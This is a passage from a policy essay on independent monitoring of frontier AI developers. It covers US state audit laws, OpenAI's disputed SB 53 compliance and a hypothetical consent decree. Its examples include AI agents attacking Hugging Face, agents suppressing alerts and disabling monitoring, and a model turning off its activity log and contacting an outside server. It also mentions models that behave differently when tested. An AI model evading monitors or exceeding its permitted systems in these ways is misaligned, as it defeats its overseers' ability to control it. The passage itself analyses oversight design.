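Nuclear engineers also have settled tests. CASE and TU Electric argued about how to run a cold hydrostatic test, but both knew what the test measured. AI evaluators often lack that shared understanding. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors), or cyberattack and weapons capabilities. An evaluator and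 a developer can therefore agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

A model is harder to monitor than a reactor, which stays in one place, because a developer can run hundreds of copies at once and use them internally long before the public sees the model. California's complaint against OpenAI says the company learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. A monitor in OpenAI's offices would have noticed nothing. But copying also helps the monitor, because an evaluator can put one copy through hundreds of dangerous tests while the others keep working, which is impossible with a reactor. The developer can also switch off every copy on its own servers, but not stolen or published copies.

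The last difference is that AI developers face more competition than TU Electric did. TU Electric lost money every day Comanche Peak was delayed, but no rival was about to open a competing plant and take its customers. An AI developer that pauses for a month may lose customers to a company that does not, so it has more reason to resist a pause clause.

### How many models fit into one dispute?

OpenAI's releases in 2026 give a rough idea of the pace. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the week before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, an article written with Beatrice Nolan, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. That makes four releases, with three gaps between them, in about 210 days:

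210 days ÷ 3 gaps = 70 days between releases

If the preview and the full version of GPT-5.6 count as one model, the average gap is 105 days. The version numbers suggest that OpenAI also released models between 5.3 and 5.6 that these articles do not mention, so the real gap was probably shorter.

| Period | New models at one every 70 days | New models at one every 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meeting cycle, as in OpenAI's agreement with California | About 1 | About 1 |
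| One-year hearing, as under the NRC's new rules | About 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Three-year dispute, as over the scaling calculations at Comanche Peak | About 16 | About 10 |
| Five-year term, like CASE's | About 26 | About 17 |

Seven months of releases from one company are too little evidence to predict the next five years. OpenAI could pause, or AI could speed up the company's research further. But even at half the slower rate, OpenAI would release about five models during a three-year dispute.

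An escalation clause without deadlines would fail first. When CASE and TU Electric finally resolved the scaling dispute, the instruments were still in the plant, but an AI developer could win a similar dispute by waiting for the next release. Clauses that name particular models would fail soon afterwards. So would annual reports, because each would cover about five models, most of which would already have successors. Quarterly meetings are a borderline case, since a model released at a random point in the cycle would come out about six weeks before the next meeting, on average.

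Clauses on staff interviews, protection for employees and the monitor's payment terms would last much longer, because they concern people and management habits, which change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest periodic reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

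### What bargaining offers

Negotiated monitoring can start quickly. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers, but the audits will start almost 18 months after the law was signed. At one release every 70 days, about eight models would come out in that time.

The legislature moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that a senator filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and that the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May. The long wait comes after passage and gives auditors roughly a year and a half to build their expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A private agreement can start with the few evaluators who are ready now, and the parties can rewrite a bad test without going back to a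 legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the same problem from the government's side. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. A one-year agreement could test a reporting deadline or a pause rule before a state wrote it into law. This would work only if the parties published the results, including the failures.

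Evaluators inside a company can also examine systems before the public gets them. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in pre-release tests, and that developers fixed these problems before launch. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions, so a hearing over a public release would not have covered them.

Even if Congress created a licensing hearing, it would be slow. A board that took a year to review GPT-5.3-Codex would rule in February 2027, after at least three more releases. The ruling might still be useful if it dealt with the developer's monitoring or honesty, because problems with those carry over from one model to the next. A ruling on the model's own capabilities would mostly be out of date.

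### Why the bargain may fail anyway

Outside monitors need leverage as well as speed, because a developer can otherwise ignore them, and few outsiders have much leverage at present. Those who do get an agreement then need qualified people. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the main threshold in state law, 10²⁶ training operations, but cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

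Apollo's current project at OpenAI gives a rough sense of the work involved. It uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months, and covers one kind of risk. If every new model needed that much work:

- (200 − 30) models ÷ 3 years ≈ 57 models a year
- 57 × 24 person-months ≈ 1,360 person-months a year
- 1,360 ÷ 12 ≈ 113 people working full time

Many of those models will be less capable than the frontier by then, and evaluators can reuse tests, so the actual need for this kind of review could be much smaller. But a full audit would also cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, information security and management. The world could train a few hundred evaluators by 2030, but it will be harder to find enough good ones by 2028 while AI companies compete to hire them.

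The Carnegie report shows how small the pool of experts is. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer worked for the California agency that receives AI incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an evaluator may be judging a future employer.

Hiring more auditors would not solve the problem of who chooses them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He said this even though METR takes no fee. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and outcome of an assessment.

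One proposal ranks audits on four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the second is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Any agreement signed today therefore has to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

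Findings can also arrive after a release. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* alleges that Google appeared to give users a new frontier model for seven days while pointing to its evaluation of the previous one. If so, even a ten-day review started at release would have finished too late. The review has to start during training or when employees first use the model.

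The same newsletter reports that xAI, a rival of OpenAI, promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. An agreement between California and OpenAI would not have affected xAI. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage while leaving the public exposed to the least careful ones.

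When other companies can reproduce a risk, an agreement with one company is a poor way to control it. A law that covers every large developer works better, even if its requirements are weaker.

### Audits and disclosure required by law

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on a common template. A developer has to comply with a state's law if people there can use its models, even if the company is based elsewhere.

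| Law | What it covers | How often | Who does the checking | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, risk assessments and serious incidents | Framework reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The developer, which reports to the state | January 2026 |
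| California SB 813 | The safety and risks of AI systems | No required audit | Voluntary, state-approved verification organisations | Signed September 2026; the state is still setting up the scheme |
| California AB 1405 | The registration and independence of AI auditors | Auditors report material changes within 90 days | A state agency keeps the register | Registration required from 2029 under the original timetable |
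| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents | No annual audit | The developer, which reports to the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Every year | An independent auditor that the developer hires | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the company to follow it. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

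The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which covers only disasters such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, unless it occurs during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during a cyber evaluation, might not have been reportable.

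California's two auditor laws govern who may audit AI companies, but neither requires a company to get an audit. Under AB 1405, auditors cannot assess their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They also cannot assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that one of the laws lets an audit reduce a company's legal liability, which gives developers a reason to volunteer. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to meet some of the deadlines about a year early.

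Latham & Watkins point out that New York's law shares much of California's template and that neither law has a counterpart to the Illinois audit. The Illinois auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial conflicts. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

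An annual audit cannot catch a fault in a model that lasts 70 days, but it can reveal whether the developer keeps breaking its own rules. Its main weakness, which Facebook's privacy assessments shared, is that the auditor will largely be testing the company against a framework the company wrote. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but for many frontier AI risks no such standards exist yet.

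California may go further. Newsom's expert panel recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also proposed cutting the 15-day incident deadline to 48 hours and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters reports that the panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations, a step that would stop companies from choosing their own monitors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). None of this is law yet, and Congress had passed none of its own audit bills by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

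### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Its first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

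The second accusation is stronger. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the state laws. According to Forlini, OpenAI promised in it to assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk. The contents page lists these as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction (abbreviated as CBRN), harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

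OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match the legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would help show that it followed the framework, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, by the time it deploys a model. The statute counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. On the published evidence, the Midas Project therefore has a good argument on loss of control. Its argument on manipulation is weaker because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

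No court appears to have ruled on either accusation. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law, and Bonta based his November lawsuit on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. These duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so if a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the total of at most $3 million would be less than 0.6 percent of the company's annual revenue.

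A negotiated agreement could settle this sort of dispute more quickly. It could name an arbiter to interpret the developer's promises within days, and require the developer to follow the stricter reading until the arbiter rules.

### A hypothetical agreement for one developer

Suppose a state attorney general settles a lawsuit with an AI developer, and a judge enters the terms as a consent decree. The state picks a six-person evaluation team from a list of qualified organisations, and the developer pays into an account it does not control. The numbers below are illustrative.

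| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training trigger | A review starts when a training run passes 10²⁶ operations, and again each time the total doubles |
| Capability trigger | A review starts when a model reaches a high-risk threshold, or before more than 100 employees use it as an agent |
| Incident trigger | A review starts when an agent enters an unauthorised system or disables a monitor, whoever discovers it |
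| Notice and access | The developer gives notice within 24 hours, then access within 3 days, or within 12 hours after an incident |
| Findings | The evaluators report within 10 days of getting access |
| Answers | The developer has 5 days to answer an ordinary finding and 24 hours for a severe one |
| Automatic pause | A severe finding, a late answer or a confirmed incident cuts off the model's tools for up to 14 days, unless the arbiter orders otherwise |
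| Arbiter | One of three experts named in advance decides within 5 days |
| Penalty | The developer pays one day's average revenue for each day it breaks a pause |
| Renewal | The parties review the triggers every 90 days and renew the agreement after 12 months; the old terms continue until new ones replace them |

The training trigger exists because a review that waits for the release date will often finish late. The capability trigger covers improvements that do not need a larger training run. The pause cuts off tools such as internet access and code execution, but lets training that does not need them continue. A full 14-day pause would take up a fifth of a 70-day release cycle. That is a serious disruption, but a developer might accept it to end a lawsuit that threatened its whole testing programme.

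The renewal rule prevents the developer from escaping the agreement by refusing to negotiate. Without it, the developer could wait out the twelve months and let the agreement lapse just before its most dangerous release.

### One finding, from trigger to repair

In a hypothetical case, a training run passes the threshold on day 0. The developer gives notice on day 1, and the evaluators get access on day 4. They run the model as an agent 200 times, and in four runs it switches off its activity log and then tries to reach an outside server. The example is plausible because OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press account of California's lawsuit.

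The evaluators report a severe finding on day 14, and the developer has to cut off the model's access to tools. On day 15 the developer responds that a mistake in the test software caused all four cases. The evaluators disagree, and the arbiter looks at the logs and rejects the explanation on day 20. The developer then changes the model's training and permissions, and the evaluators repeat the 200 runs. This time they see no attempts, and the pause ends on day 26.

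Everyone has met the deadlines, and the whole process has taken a little over a third of a release cycle. But the second test is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the repair only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 2 percent to 0.5 percent:

- Chance of seeing no attempts in 200 runs: 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent
- Expected attempts if the developer then runs 1,000 agents: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

The evaluators would need about 600 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt at that rate. This assumes the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it can recognise the test, more runs will not help much. The agreement should therefore set the number of repeat runs according to how many agents the developer plans to use, and the evaluators should also check records of ordinary work.

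The timetable also has a gap at the start. Up to 100 employees could have used the model with its tools switched on for the first 14 days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, so a similar attack could have begun and ended before the evaluators had access. Answering letters faster would not close this gap, so the developer would need automatic controls that cut off an agent when it leaves its permitted systems. The evaluators would have to test those controls before the training run began.

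A dishonest developer could also avoid the trigger by undercounting its training operations or calling a new model an update. The evaluators could check its claims against computing records, but only if the access clause covers those records. Developers will resist granting that access, since Anthropic has already described such information as commercially sensitive.

The arbiter's order would bind only the company that signed. If a competitor's model had the same fault, the competitor could release it on day 20 without telling anyone. The attorney general could warn other developers about the fault if the confidentiality clause allowed it, but could not make them pause.
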